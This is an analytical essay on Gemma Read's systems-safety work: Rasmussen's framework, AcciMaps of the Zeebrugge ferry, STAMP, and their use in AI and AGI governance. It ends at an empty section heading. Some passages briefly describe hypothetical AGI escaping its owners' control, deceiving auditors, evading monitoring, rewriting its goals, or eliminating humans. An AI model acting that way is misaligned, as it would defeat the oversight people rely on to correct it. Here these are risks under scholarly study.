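# Gemma Read on Rasmussen's risk management framework, systems thinking and AI governance

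## Read's field and the methods she uses

Gemma Read is Professor of Psychology at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) in Queensland, Australia, where she directs the Centre for Human Factors and Systems Science. Her field, human factors and ergonomics, aims to improve safety and wellbeing by studying how people interact with technology and organisations. Her university profile, UniSC's *Gemma Read*, lists undergraduate degrees in law and behavioural science and a doctorate in human factors from Monash University. She started out at Transport Safety Victoria, a state regulator, and an older profile, UniSC's *Associate Professor Gemma Read*, dates her work on transport from 2006. According to UniSC's *Improving safety at rail level crossings using systems human factors and ergonomics*, she was chief investigator of research whose team advised on an Australian standard for railway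 crossings, released in 2020. Her recent projects range from drones to AI tools that help clinicians make decisions.

Read has also applied her field's methods to AI safety, with Paul Salmon, Scott McLean and others. Their work implies that safe AI depends on controls at every level of society, from lawmakers down to equipment, as well as on the technology itself. The methods come from work on older hazards such as ferries, chemical plants and aircraft.

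They share a unit of study, the sociotechnical system, meaning the people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome. In *Humanity, system and safety*, an interview with Flight Safety Australia, Read explained why this matters using a 2007 crash at a level crossing in Kerang, where a truck hit a train and 11 passengers died. The crossing had flashing lights but no boom gates. The driver had used it once a week for seven years, at about the same time of day, and had never seen the lights flash. On the day of the crash he was running late. In Read's account, he looked but didn't see the lights flashing because he had learned not to expect it. A jury acquitted him of culpable driving. Read argues that an investigator who stops at "human error" learns little, since another person in the same situation would probably do the same at some point. A boom gate might have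 caught the driver's attention, and the system includes the people who decide which crossings get one.

### Rasmussen's framework

Jens Rasmussen, who worked at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, started with control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then pushed his group towards the people operating the plants, then towards their managers, and in the end towards lawmakers. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, brings these together by treating safety as a problem of control. Somebody has to keep a dangerous process within safe limits, and the job is spread over a hierarchy that runs from government to the work itself. (Rasmussen's framework has nothing to do with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, despite the similar name.)

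| Level | What it passes down | What should come back up to it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews and accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions | Observations and data |
| Work | None: this is the hazardous process | None |

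People at each level have to interpret what they receive and add detail that people above them could not know. Legislators weigh safety against employment and trade when they write a law. Regulators and industry bodies turn the law into rules for certain kinds of workplace, and a company fits those rules to its own equipment. The upward flow of information matters just as much, because no controller can do better than its information allows. For example, a regulator cannot correct for near misses it never hears about.

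In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) compare two ways of hitting a target. A gunner calculates a shell's path in advance and misses if anything changes after firing, while a homing missile tracks the target and keeps correcting its course. Safety based on fixed rules resembles the shell, and they want something closer to the missile because conditions keep changing. Technology changes faster than management does, and the law is slower still. Rasmussen reports that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. Laws that set a goal and let the company choose the method are one way around this delay, but they work only if the company understands its own hazards and somebody checks.

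Rasmussen also had a theory of how a safe system becomes unsafe. Nobody follows rules to the letter at work, which is why "working to rule" can serve as a form of strike. Instructions leave many choices open, and people settle them by trying small variations on what they did before. Rasmussen pictures these variations as movement inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work stops being safe. Management pushes away from the economic boundary by demanding efficiency, while staff drift away from the workload boundary by looking for easier ways to work. Both movements carry behaviour towards the safety boundary.

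People rarely notice how close they are to an accident. When a system has several backup defences, breaching one has no visible effect, and how much danger a person is in depends on what other people have done to the other defences. Everyone can make sensible local decisions while the system as a whole becomes less safe. Eventually an ordinary slip triggers an accident. Rasmussen argues that if that slip had not happened, another would very likely have triggered an accident later.

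This is also why Rasmussen doubted some common remedies. People tend to use up a wider safety margin when they are given one, and safety campaigns counter the drift only while they last. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise coping near it.

Rasmussen supports his theory of migration with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, where he sees drift under pressure to cut costs rather than a coincidence of independent failures. Because all four cases are disasters, they don't show how many organisations were under the same pressure, drifted a little and stopped. I would call the theory a persuasive interpretation of accidents rather than a measured law. Work on it continues, and UniSC lists Read among the investigators on a June 2026 grant for a dynamic model of safety migration in road transport.

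### Building an AcciMap of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster

An AcciMap is a diagram that places the causes of an accident on the levels of Rasmussen's framework and links them. The version in Rasmussen and Svedung has six rows, which differ slightly from the levels described earlier. From top to bottom, these are government, regulators and associations, company management (together with local government), technical and operational management, physical events and people's actions, and equipment and surroundings. One of their worked cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that left Zeebrugge for Dover on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, carrying about 459 passengers and a crew of 80. It capsized four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall.

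The analyst begins with the critical event, the moment when control of the hazard is lost, and everything else on the map has to connect to it. On the ferry, the critical event was seawater flooding the car deck and destroying the ship's stability.

Then the analyst fills in the bottom row, the physical scene. The ferry's design suited the Dover–Calais route, where berths could load both car decks. Zeebrugge had a single-level berth, so the crew had to flood ballast tanks to lower the bow before vehicles could reach the upper deck. The ship was still about 0.8 metres down at the bow when it left. The bridge had no light to show whether the doors were closed.

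The next row up lists the events and actions in order. The crewman responsible for closing the doors slept through the call to stations in his quarters. The bosun, the last man to leave the car deck, saw nobody at the doors but did not close them, because that had never been part of his duties. The chief officer, who was in charge of loading, thought his duty was to make sure somebody was at the door controls. The captain received no report about the doors and asked for none. He then accelerated to 18 knots. Later tests showed that this speed raised a bow wave two metres above the top of the bow spade, the ramp-like structure at the front of the ship. Water came in, and the ship lurched.

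The map shows, above the events, decisions people made during normal work, often long before. The ship's standing orders belong with operational management under Rasmussen and Svedung's placement rules. They required the captain to assume that the ship was ready unless someone reported a problem, and they did not cover closing the bow doors. Memos pressed officers to leave Zeebrugge early, so loading officers routinely went to the bridge without waiting the three minutes it took to see the doors close. The company had also put fewer deck officers on the Zeebrugge run than on the Calais one, without rethinking who did what.

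Company management has its own row. A captain had asked for indicator lights for the doors. One manager responded by asking whether the bridge needed a light to show that the storekeeper was "awake and sober", and the company refused the request. The company's ships had already sailed with bow or stern doors open at least five times. Management knew about some of these sailings and did not warn the other captains.

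The top two rows stay nearly empty. Rasmussen and Svedung's notes on the official inquiry contain little at those levels except that the smaller crew satisfied the regulations. Rasmussen's separate map of conflicts in shipping, which draws on other ferry and tanker accidents, suggests that these rows might include competition in the depressed market of the 1980s, which neutralised the insurers and national administrations that should have held shipowners in check. An AcciMap can show only what the investigation behind it covered, so a blank row may mean that nothing went wrong at that level or that nobody looked. Read and three colleagues found a similar gap in 2026, when they sorted findings from 84 sources on technology-facilitated partner violence into Rasmussen's levels. According to the abstract on UniSC's page, most of the factors were near the bottom because the literature contained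 little about the wider system.

Finally, the analyst draws the links between these factors. The single-level berth leads to the ballast, which leads to the low bow and then the flooded deck. Time pressure leads an officer to leave before the doors close, and the refusal to fit the lights leaves the captain unable to tell whether they are closed. The links make the crewman's sleeping seem like one of several ways the ship could have sailed with its doors open.

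Rasmussen and Svedung want the map to include everyone whose decision could have changed the outcome, whether or not they broke a rule. They include a factor if changing it could improve safety, and they put this ahead of representing the facts truthfully. That makes sense if the aim is prevention, but it leaves a lot to judgement, so two careful analysts could draw different maps of the same disaster. Each map also covers only one accident, so Rasmussen and Svedung merge several into a "generic" AcciMap for a whole activity, such as transporting dangerous goods by road.

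### STAMP and the control structure

Employees at the ferry company sent repeated warnings up the hierarchy in memos, but no one acted on them. Failures of this kind are central to the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built STAMP partly on Rasmussen's work. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) starts from safety constraints, the conditions that must hold for a system to stay safe. In her model, an accident means that the system failed to enforce one of these constraints.

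Her example of a chemical reactor in England shows why she prefers this to looking for the part that broke. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. Its programmers had instructions to make it leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. The catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. It left the controls as they were, as specified, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

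No component failed, so more reliable components would not have helped. The design lacked a constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. The software therefore needs a rule to open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

In STAMP, each constraint needs a controller to enforce it. The controller may be a person, a piece of software or an organisation. It needs a goal and control actions, which are its means of acting on the process below it and can be anything from a valve command to a regulation. It also needs feedback on how the process is behaving, and a model of the process's current state and how it can change. Many accidents happen when this model doesn't match the actual process. Leveson cites accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which instruments indicated that a valve had moved when they had only detected power reaching it, and operators acted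 reasonably on that false information.

A later guide to STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The action is missing when the system needs it: the brakes do not engage on landing.
- The action itself creates the danger: the brakes engage during a normal takeoff.
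- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: the brakes engage too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, so the analyst has to state the context each time.

The ferry case fits this scheme well. The constraint was that the ship must not go to sea with its bow doors open. The captain was a controller, the order to sail was his control action, and in his model of the process the doors were closed. His only feedback was silence, which the standing orders told him to take as a sign that all was well. The indicator lights would have given him better feedback. One level up, the company controlled the captain through its standing orders. It also had feedback, from earlier sailings with the doors open, but did not use it.

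Connected together, these loops form a control structure, a diagram of who controls whom, by what means, and what information comes back. Leveson's general version has two hierarchies side by side, each with the legislature at the top. One covers the development of a system and runs down to design and manufacturing. The other covers its operation and runs down to the physical process. The arrows show responsibility and authority but do not imply obedience. The *STPA Handbook* notes that a pilot may sometimes have good reason to ignore an instruction from air traffic control.

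### How the two differ

An AcciMap traces the causes of something that has already happened. A control structure shows what should keep a system safe, so an analyst can draw one before any accident, and even before the system exists. The *STPA Handbook* recommends starting before the main design decisions, so that the analysis can shape them. Read has also used control structures this way, coauthoring a 2026 study that proposed one for drones and compared it with the existing arrangements.

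Leveson argues more specifically that her predecessors Rasmussen and Svedung still describe events as chains of cause and effect, concentrate on what happens after a hazard is released, and treat engineering design as external to their model. She also says her own analyses were more complete than the official accident reports, but she invented the method and called the trials informal. More than twenty years later, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still describes scientific comparisons with traditional tools as only beginning.

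A control structure drawn in advance for a new technology is harder to check than an AcciMap, which a reader can compare with the findings of an accident inquiry. Without such findings, an analyst can list every law, audit and report that seems necessary and still not know which of them would prevent a disaster.

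## The argument for AI controls at every level, and its support in expert judgement and reviews

Read's group argues that nobody can make AI safe by working on the AI alone. Her colleague Paul Salmon gave the plainest version in February 2025, in an article that UniSC republished as *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. Salmon wrote it without Read. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

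1. Safety emerges from interactions among all the parts of a sociotechnical system, so no single part can guarantee it.
2. An AI is one part of such a system.
3. Controls on the AI alone therefore cannot make the system safe.

Salmon also argues against relying on regulation alone. He welcomes the EU's AI Act but sees law as one part of a network that also needs codes of practice, standards, training, procedures, security controls, and ways to report incidents and learn from them. He wants controls on every interaction in the system, including those between AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). He says researchers have barely studied interactions between these agents.

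### Does the conclusion follow?

Leveson's chemical reactor example supports the idea that safety emerges from interactions, because every component worked as specified and the plant still discharged its contents. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) apply this idea to AI in *From Silos to Systems*, arguing that analysts who study a model or its training data in isolation overlook hazards that come from how components interact and from the company's development process. But they take the premise from Leveson's field, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. The premise also doesn't establish how much each part matters. For example, a flight's safety depends on the crew, the airline and air traffic control, but they can do little to prevent a crash if a wing breaks off.

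It is easy to see an AI lending model as one part of a system, because a bank can buy an accurate model and still treat applicants unfairly if its staff misuse the results. It is harder to see artificial general intelligence (AGI) this way. In this literature, AGI means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, and can learn and improve itself. An AGI might persuade its supervisors, rewrite its own goals or reorganise the company around it. Because it could change all the other parts of the system, it is not much like a component such as a valve or a pilot.

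Even if both premises are true, they show only that safety needs something besides controls on the AI, not that every level of society needs its own controls or which controls would work. To support those conclusions, the group also needs Rasmussen's claim that people at each level, from lawmakers to front-line staff, know and do things that people at the other levels cannot.

The modest conclusion has support outside human factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists incident reporting, clear allocation of responsibility and whistleblower protection among the practices for governing AI risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published an argument that even well-executed model evaluations are insufficient. The argument includes a complaint, though, that people managing AI risk have no framework for comparing places to intervene, such as data, models, applications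 and policies. Asking for controls at every level postpones that comparison.

### Three classes of control

The group sorts the controls it wants for AGI into three classes, which appear on a project page, UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*:

- Controls on designers and developers, to ensure that they create safe systems.
- Controls inside the AGI, such as morals, "common sense", operating procedures and decision rules.
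- Controls in the wider system where the AGI will operate, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure.

The Australian Research Council funded a three-year project to design and test controls of each kind. The page also lists the group's founding paper on AGI, which Read did not coauthor. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) considered how 15 categories of human factors method might help to design "Prometheus", an imaginary AGI from the writer Max Tegmark. They concluded that all 15 could contribute, although some methods would need extending. This is a judgement by members of the field about their own methods, which nobody had tried on a real AGI.

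One objection to the whole argument is that a sufficiently capable AI could defeat the controls around it by deceiving auditors, evading monitoring or acting faster than any regulator. The outcome would then depend far more on the AI's own design than on the wider system.

The group concedes part of this. In their literature review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) warn that the first controls may stop working as an AGI redesigns and improves itself. They also repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people will get only one chance to manage AGI properly.

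However, the company that designs an AI has deadlines, a budget and perhaps a regulator. Lawmakers can require tests before release, and managers can give safety staff the power to stop a project. Controls on developers therefore keep much of their value even if the finished AI could escape every control placed around it, but monitoring and incident reporting would lose most of theirs. This loss is a serious problem for an approach based on Rasmussen, who wanted safety to work like a homing missile that keeps correcting its course. Correction requires feedback, and people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still change the system afterwards.

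The reply is much weaker for an AI that its operators can still switch off or retrain, because the outer controls have time to catch mistakes. The group's argument is stronger for these systems than for the superintelligent AGI that worries its members most.

### Read's own answers

In 2023, Read and nine other human factors researchers each answered three questions about AGI: what the main risks are, which human factors concepts matter most, and how their discipline could help. Each wrote independently, with a guideline of 500 words for all three answers, and Salmon collated the results. Because the answers are signed, they show Read's own views more clearly than her coauthored papers do.

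Read described two risks that she called existential. In one, an AGI asked to solve problems such as climate change and armed conflict concludes, "probably correctly" in her view, that humans are the cause, and removes them or greatly reduces their numbers. In the other, AGI systems protect people and make life comfortable. People no longer have to work or solve hard problems, and they lose their chances to learn, their sense of purpose and their say over humanity's future.

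The comfortable future supports the group's argument for controls at every level better than a story about a rogue machine does. The AGI in it does what people asked, so an engineer could check it against its specification and find no fault. The harm lies in the work and challenge that society gave up, and it is up to governments and the public to decide how much of both to keep.

Read expected many traditional ideas in her own field, human factors, to become redundant once AGI was mature and widespread, because people probably could not monitor or control it through interfaces that human developers had designed. The AGI would probably design the interfaces itself. Workload, usability and an individual's awareness of the situation might still deserve attention, but she thought concepts about whole systems would matter more.

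She drew these from sociotechnical systems theory and distributed cognition. One goal of sociotechnical systems theory is joint optimisation, which means designing social arrangements and technology together. Read applied this to government and regulation, which she wanted to evolve along with AGI so that people would not "force-fit our old ways of doing things" onto it. She also suggested that the theory's values, such as treating humans as assets and technology as a tool to assist them, could inform attempts to give an AGI acceptable values. Distributed cognition treats thinking as a process shared between people and their tools. Read thought it could help researchers understand people whom AGI had connected to each other and to machines, for example through brain–computer interfaces.

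She advised bringing computer scientists, ethicists, lawyers and regulators into the design process with human factors specialists. She wrote that human factors methods can identify what might go wrong, but that the best recommendations come from working with the people who will have to carry them out. She therefore wanted her field to engage policymakers and developers immediately. She listed the main obstacles as time and her colleagues' limited ability to influence AGI development.

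Read mentions neither Rasmussen nor STAMP in her answers, although Salmon mentions STAMP in his. No known text in her own name explicitly connects Rasmussen's framework to AI. The recent AI papers on her UniSC profile are on other subjects, such as whether the Australian public would accept AI for suicide prevention. The link between the framework and AI therefore comes from the group's work as a whole. Her call for government and regulation to evolve with the technology is compatible with Rasmussen's levels, but she did not derive it from them.

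### Where her coauthors disagreed

Nancy Cooke, who directs a centre for human, AI and robot teaming at Arizona State University, rejected the idea that AGI is possible. She argued that humans and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that developers should build narrow systems for work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. She thought that AGI, if it did arrive, would pose the same risks as guns, planes or social media, which people can use for good or evil. By 2025 Salmon reported that many experts thought AGI was close. Cooke's doubt that AGI is possible looks less plausible now, but her comparison with older technologies doesn't depend on it.

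Chris Baber of the University of Birmingham doubted that alignment, a control inside the AI meant to make its values match human ones, could solve the risks of AGI. In his account, alignment researchers treat human values as quantities that an AI can maximise, whereas people work out what they value through stories, negotiation and the consequences they live through. Writing down better quantities could start an arms race between the human version and the AGI's. If Baber is right, people who give up on the outer controls cannot safely rely on the AI's design either.

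Peter Hancock of the University of Central Florida, a coauthor of the group's founding paper, doubted that human factors would make much difference. He wrote that companies adopt human-centred methods when these help profits and drop them when they seem to threaten returns. He also thought that professional standards take too long to affect a technology that moves this fast, and he expected an AGI to win any contest over the limits people place on it.

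The paper's closing summary reports a "clear consensus" that AGI could pose a significant threat to human health and wellbeing. That is a generous reading of ten answers that include Cooke's. Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, was also far more worried about people trusting existing systems as though they were AGI. The consensus that human factors should have a role is less surprising, since the organisers asked only human factors researchers and one of the three questions was how the discipline could help. The answers are informed opinions and contain no evidence that controls at any particular level work.

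### What the literature reviews found

The 2021 review tried to collect more systematic evidence. On 26 August 2020, McLean and colleagues searched three academic databases for terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "technological singularity" combined with words for risk and safety. They accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles in English. The search produced 136 records, of which 39 were duplicates. They screened the rest, kept 11 and added five from the reference lists, for a total of 16.

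Eight of the 16 were philosophical discussions. Five used some kind of modelling, two assessed existing standards or legal arrangements, and one was a survey. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories:

- an AGI escaping the control of its owners or managers
- an AGI receiving or developing unsafe goals
- a race that leads developers to build an unsafe AGI
- an AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
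- inadequate management of AGI, including weak risk standards and law
- existential risks to humanity in general

They borrowed a division of controls into societal measures such as regulating research, external constraints such as confining the AGI, and internal constraints such as safe goals. They judged that each type had many limitations and that people might need to combine them. Only one of the 16 studies did so, a 2017 model by Barrett and Baum that traced routes to catastrophe and included review boards, containment and the safety of the AGI's goals. The two assessments found that the main international standard for risk management had critical shortcomings for AGI, and that the United Nations needed stronger powers to deal with the threat.

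These findings show a gap in the research, but they don't show that combined controls are safer. The 16 studies mostly proposed controls, and there was no AGI to test them on. Only three described what their AGI would do. The search left out conference papers, books and preprints. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences, so the review may have missed much of the technical work on controls inside the AI. The search also predates ChatGPT's release by more than two years.

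*Factors That Influence Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Violence* (Liddell, McKillop and colleagues, 2026), a review Read coauthored, uses Rasmussen's levels explicitly, though its subject is not AI. It groups the factors from 84 sources into 28 themes. Most factors were at the lower levels and concerned perpetrators, victim-survivors, their social surroundings, and the capabilities of devices and software. The few at higher levels mostly concerned inadequate responses by government, the courts, technology regulators and police.

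Few causes of this abuse have been identified at the top of the system, but, as with a blank row on an AcciMap, this may only mean that nobody looked there. The causes may therefore not lie mainly with individuals and their devices. Interviewing victims or examining a phone is easier than showing that a weak regulator made abuse more likely. Liddell and colleagues ask future researchers to study the whole system.

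Read coauthored a 2026 study that used AcciMaps to combine 49 investigation reports on trains that passed stop signals. According to its abstract on UniSC's *Professor Gemma Read* page, accident investigators similarly tend to aim their corrective actions at individuals, especially the driver, and may miss lessons about the wider system.

However, if few researchers have looked at the top levels, nobody knows how much they contribute, so the empty rows aren't evidence that new controls there would help. The same caution applies to AGI, where McLean and colleagues found that most of the modelling studies considered only one of the three types of control.

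### Testing whether organisations can use the NIST framework

Researchers outside the group have tried something closer to an experiment. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) asked whether an organisation could use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to control an AI in practice. They drew on Rasmussen's idea that risk management depends on coordination across levels, and Leveson's idea that safety depends on control, feedback and authority.

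They set their test in a consumer lending company. GPT-5.5, a large language model, played one of four employees: a senior executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager or the owner of the AI system. The AI system was either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications. The employee faced one of three problems: a poorly justified decision against a borrower, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, or staff who had drifted from the intended workflow and relied too heavily on the AI. The model answered each combination five times, giving 120 responses in total.

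A language model then scored each answer on whether the NIST framework fitted the system, whether the proposed work would plausibly reduce risk, and whether it created "governance value", for example by helping the company to see or correct a problem. To score well, a plan had to be useful to people at another level and reach somebody with the authority to act, so producing documents alone was not enough.

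All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible for what, but they differed in whether they created governance value. Senior executives did so in all 30 of their answers, business-line executives in 18 of 30, middle managers in six and system owners in three. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to authority rather than better reasoning. The people closest to the AI may notice a problem first, but they often cannot pause the system or pay for a fix.

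The type of AI mattered as well:

| Result | Loan-risk model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fully fitted the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| The answer created governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| The answer plausibly reduced risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

A loan-risk model has scores and thresholds that a company can monitor and change. With the assistant, much of the risk comes from how staff interpret its suggestions and how much they trust them. None of the 20 answers about workflow drift with the assistant received full credit for reducing risk, though the framework fully fitted the system in 16 of them.

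Of the work covered here, this comes closest to testing Rasmussen's framework on AI, and the results match it well. But the match follows partly from the study's design. Answers score well for including a plan to reach somebody with authority, and the prompts give executives that authority, so their perfect record is unsurprising. The scoring rules also treat risk reduction as a step beyond governance value, so we would expect every answer with risk reduction to have governance value too. The contrast between the two AI systems is more informative, because the rules did not require the assistant to do worse.

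Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge three main limits. They simulated employees instead of observing real ones, they studied one industry with two simplified AI systems, and nobody has validated their scoring as a measuring instrument. They argue that the simulation was a conservative test in one respect, because the simulated staff knew unusually well who did what in the company and still often failed to create governance value. Real staff may know less about who does what, but they can also phone a colleague, ask for a favour or refuse to use the system. Simons and Broniatowski propose repeating the test with human subjects or real teams, which could show whether real middle managers reach the limits of their authority as often as the simulated ones did.

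## Evidence from accidents and existing safety systems

Read and her colleagues have also mapped the causes of real accidents in which automation played a part, and drawn control structures for roads and drones to find missing controls before accidents happen. None of these studies examines an AGI, but investigation reports and current law give them a firmer basis than ten essays or a simulated lending company would.

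### Accidents involving automation

In *What is going on?* (2020), Read, O'Brien and colleagues used AcciMaps to analyse 16 investigation reports on aviation incidents and accidents involving automated systems. The most frequent causes concerned the crew's awareness of the situation, judgement and compliance with procedures. The design of the automation and the airline's policies for using it also came up often. The researchers suggested designing automation that better supports the crew's awareness and decisions. This remedy applies mainly to the equipment, although the group wants controls at every level of society.

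*Learning lessons for automated vehicle design* (Read, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) then compared automation-related accidents across several kinds of transport, including rail and shipping. Read's group later cited it to support the general point that road transport can learn from other safety-critical industries when it adopts new technology such as automated vehicles.

Jackson, Salmon and Read (2025) applied the same method to drones in *Flying uncharted skies*. They built an AcciMap for each of 14 events that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau had investigated, then merged the maps. The merged map contained 232 causes, which they sorted into 31 themes. One of its six levels was empty, and the largest share of causes was near the bottom, in equipment, everyday operations and compliance with procedures. They had expected to find causes in organisations, regulators and government, based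 on systems theory and earlier AcciMaps, but found few there.

A failed prediction should count at least a little against a theory. The usual defence is that investigators did not look at the higher levels, which may well be true. The pattern is not limited to drones, since Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us*, reviewed studies from 1990 to 2018 and also found more causes at the lower levels. But accident reports cannot test the theory if higher-level causes are taken as support for it and their absence is always explained by investigators not looking. In a fairer test, investigators would ask the same questions at every level in every case, and then count what they found.

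Hindsight is another problem, because an analyst who knows the outcome can pick out the ignored memo or the risky shortcut, though the same memos and shortcuts may exist in companies that never have an accident. The analyst also decides what counts as a cause. Read recognises part of this problem. She told Flight Safety Australia in an interview that studying only failures misses chances to learn from normal work and from cases where people rescued a situation that was going wrong. Her example was United Airlines Flight 232, whose crew crash-landed a crippled airliner at Sioux City in the late 1980s. AcciMaps of accidents leave out most such rescues, because a successful rescue rarely produces an accident report.

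### What past disasters suggest for AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the history of disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model performs on a test. They argue that people knew about the hazards before catastrophes such as Bhopal and the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on them.

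One of their cases is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The subsystem worked differently in important ways on the MAX-8, and nobody told the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Boeing had treated a good record in one setting as evidence of safety in another, and a developer could make the same mistake with an AI model's test scores.

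Their AI example is a model used to select patients for extra care. It estimated how ill patients were from their past healthcare costs. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure introduced it.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but cannot establish that the wider system is safe. They recommend senior safety roles, traceable responsibilities, serious self-examination after near misses, and a culture that rewards "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers. They expect these measures to reduce risk but never eliminate it.

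Kroll and colleagues work outside Read's group and agree with much of its argument, though both groups rely heavily on Leveson. They disagree about AGI. Read and her coauthors treat an uncontrolled AGI as a danger worth planning for, while Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical inventions, especially when these distract from the specific systems in which risk arises. Systems thinking doesn't settle this dispute, because it leaves open how much one very capable component could matter.

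Like Rasmussen's theory of drift, their conclusions come from studying failures, so they cannot show how common the same pressures are in organisations that avoid disaster.

### Who controls new technology on Australian roads

Control structures avoid some of these problems because they do not start from an accident. In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (2023), Read and her coauthors mapped the people and organisations that control the risks of new road technology in Australia. These technologies included highly automated vehicles and roadside cameras that use AI to spot drivers holding phones.

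The researchers drafted the map in three two-hour workshops, extending an earlier model of road safety in Queensland. Ten outside experts from government, research, industry and consulting then checked it in a two-hour online workshop. They had spent an average of 18.5 years in road transport before their current roles. The experts went through the map level by level, using the cameras and the automated vehicles as test cases, and pointed out missing actors, controls and feedback. The researchers revised the map and emailed it to the experts, two of whom sent further comments.

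At the top are 13 international actors, including foreign manufacturers, whose design decisions matter because Australia no longer makes cars. Below them, the map divides into one side for designing and building technology and another for operating it:

| Level | Actors in design and construction | Actors in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and legislatures | 10 | 11 |
| Government agencies, industry associations, user groups, courts and universities | 28 | 33 |
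| Operational delivery and management | 19 | 25 |
| Project management (design) or local supervision (operations) | 11 | 17 |

All ten legislative actors on the design side also appear under operations, so adding the columns would count some actors twice. The bottom level holds the activities themselves, with design, construction and testing on one side and vehicles, road users and their surroundings on the other.

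Higher levels of the map control lower ones through measures such as vehicle standards, funding, performance targets, driver licences and recalls. Feedback travels up as crash reports, software error reports, traffic offence data, research findings and lobbying. The second level has the most bodies. Read and her coauthors warn that this many bodies need to coordinate, and that a large protective structure does not necessarily work.

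They found several missing or inadequate controls:

- No independent regulator oversaw road safety. Australia planned one for automated vehicles in service, but it would probably deal mainly with operations, and the government had not settled how independent it would be.
- The national transport investigator covered aviation, rail and shipping, but not roads.
- A manufacturer that discovered a remaining weakness in its product had no duty to pass this on. It might learn, for example, that its cameras recognise objects less reliably in certain weather, and tell neither governments nor buyers.
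- Driver licensing took no account of people who operate automated vehicles.
- No law restricted imports of phones and other devices deliberately designed to evade the cameras.

The gaps in feedback are less obvious. Nobody collected data on whether the workforce had enough expertise in AI, or systematically watched for workarounds, such as drivers switching to smartwatches to avoid phone-detection cameras, or owners modifying an automated vehicle to remove its safety limits. Governments had no way to track how ordinary behaviour changes as people get used to a technology. An earlier study found that drivers using adaptive cruise control reacted more slowly to hazards and paid more attention to a secondary task. Cyclists might learn that automated cars always stop, then pull out in front of a car with a human driver.

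This last gap would let Rasmussen's drift towards the safety boundary go unmeasured on the roads.

The experts checked the map, but three of the researchers drew up the list of gaps. They used their own knowledge, the experts' unprompted remarks, and a comparison with four published control structures, for civil aviation, a military missile exercise, rail and construction. Read had coauthored the rail and construction structures. If another industry had a control that roads lacked, the team discussed whether it would help. This is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but it assumes, without testing, that the other industries are safer partly because of the controls on their diagrams.

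### Comparing the drone system with a proposed one

In *Towards safer skies*, Jackson, Salmon and Read (2026) first designed the control structure they thought safe drone operations would need. The researchers had experts review it, then compared it with Australia's existing arrangements. They found gaps at every level, proposed controls and feedback to fill them, and identified a national drone strategy as a key control.

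The same three researchers had found few high-level causes in the drone accidents, although that study could have found more. Both results can be true, because a missing law may not yet have contributed to any accident that investigators examined. But the control structure study compared current practice with a more complete design, so it was likely to find gaps, and finding them does not show how much they matter.

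Neither the road study nor the drone study compares outcomes with and without the recommended controls, so neither shows whether those controls work. In *Designing System Reforms*, Goode, Read and colleagues (2016) went beyond diagnosis. They worked with people who run outdoor activities such as canyoning and sea kayaking, and used AcciMaps of past incidents to design prevention strategies for the whole sector. Designing a strategy doesn't show that it reduces injuries, though.

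Roads would be a good place to look for such an effect because crashes are common. If some countries gained an independent crash investigator years before others, researchers could compare how their crash rates changed, although many other things affect those rates. AI catastrophes would be far too rare for this method, so evidence about controls on AI will have to come from smaller incidents.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

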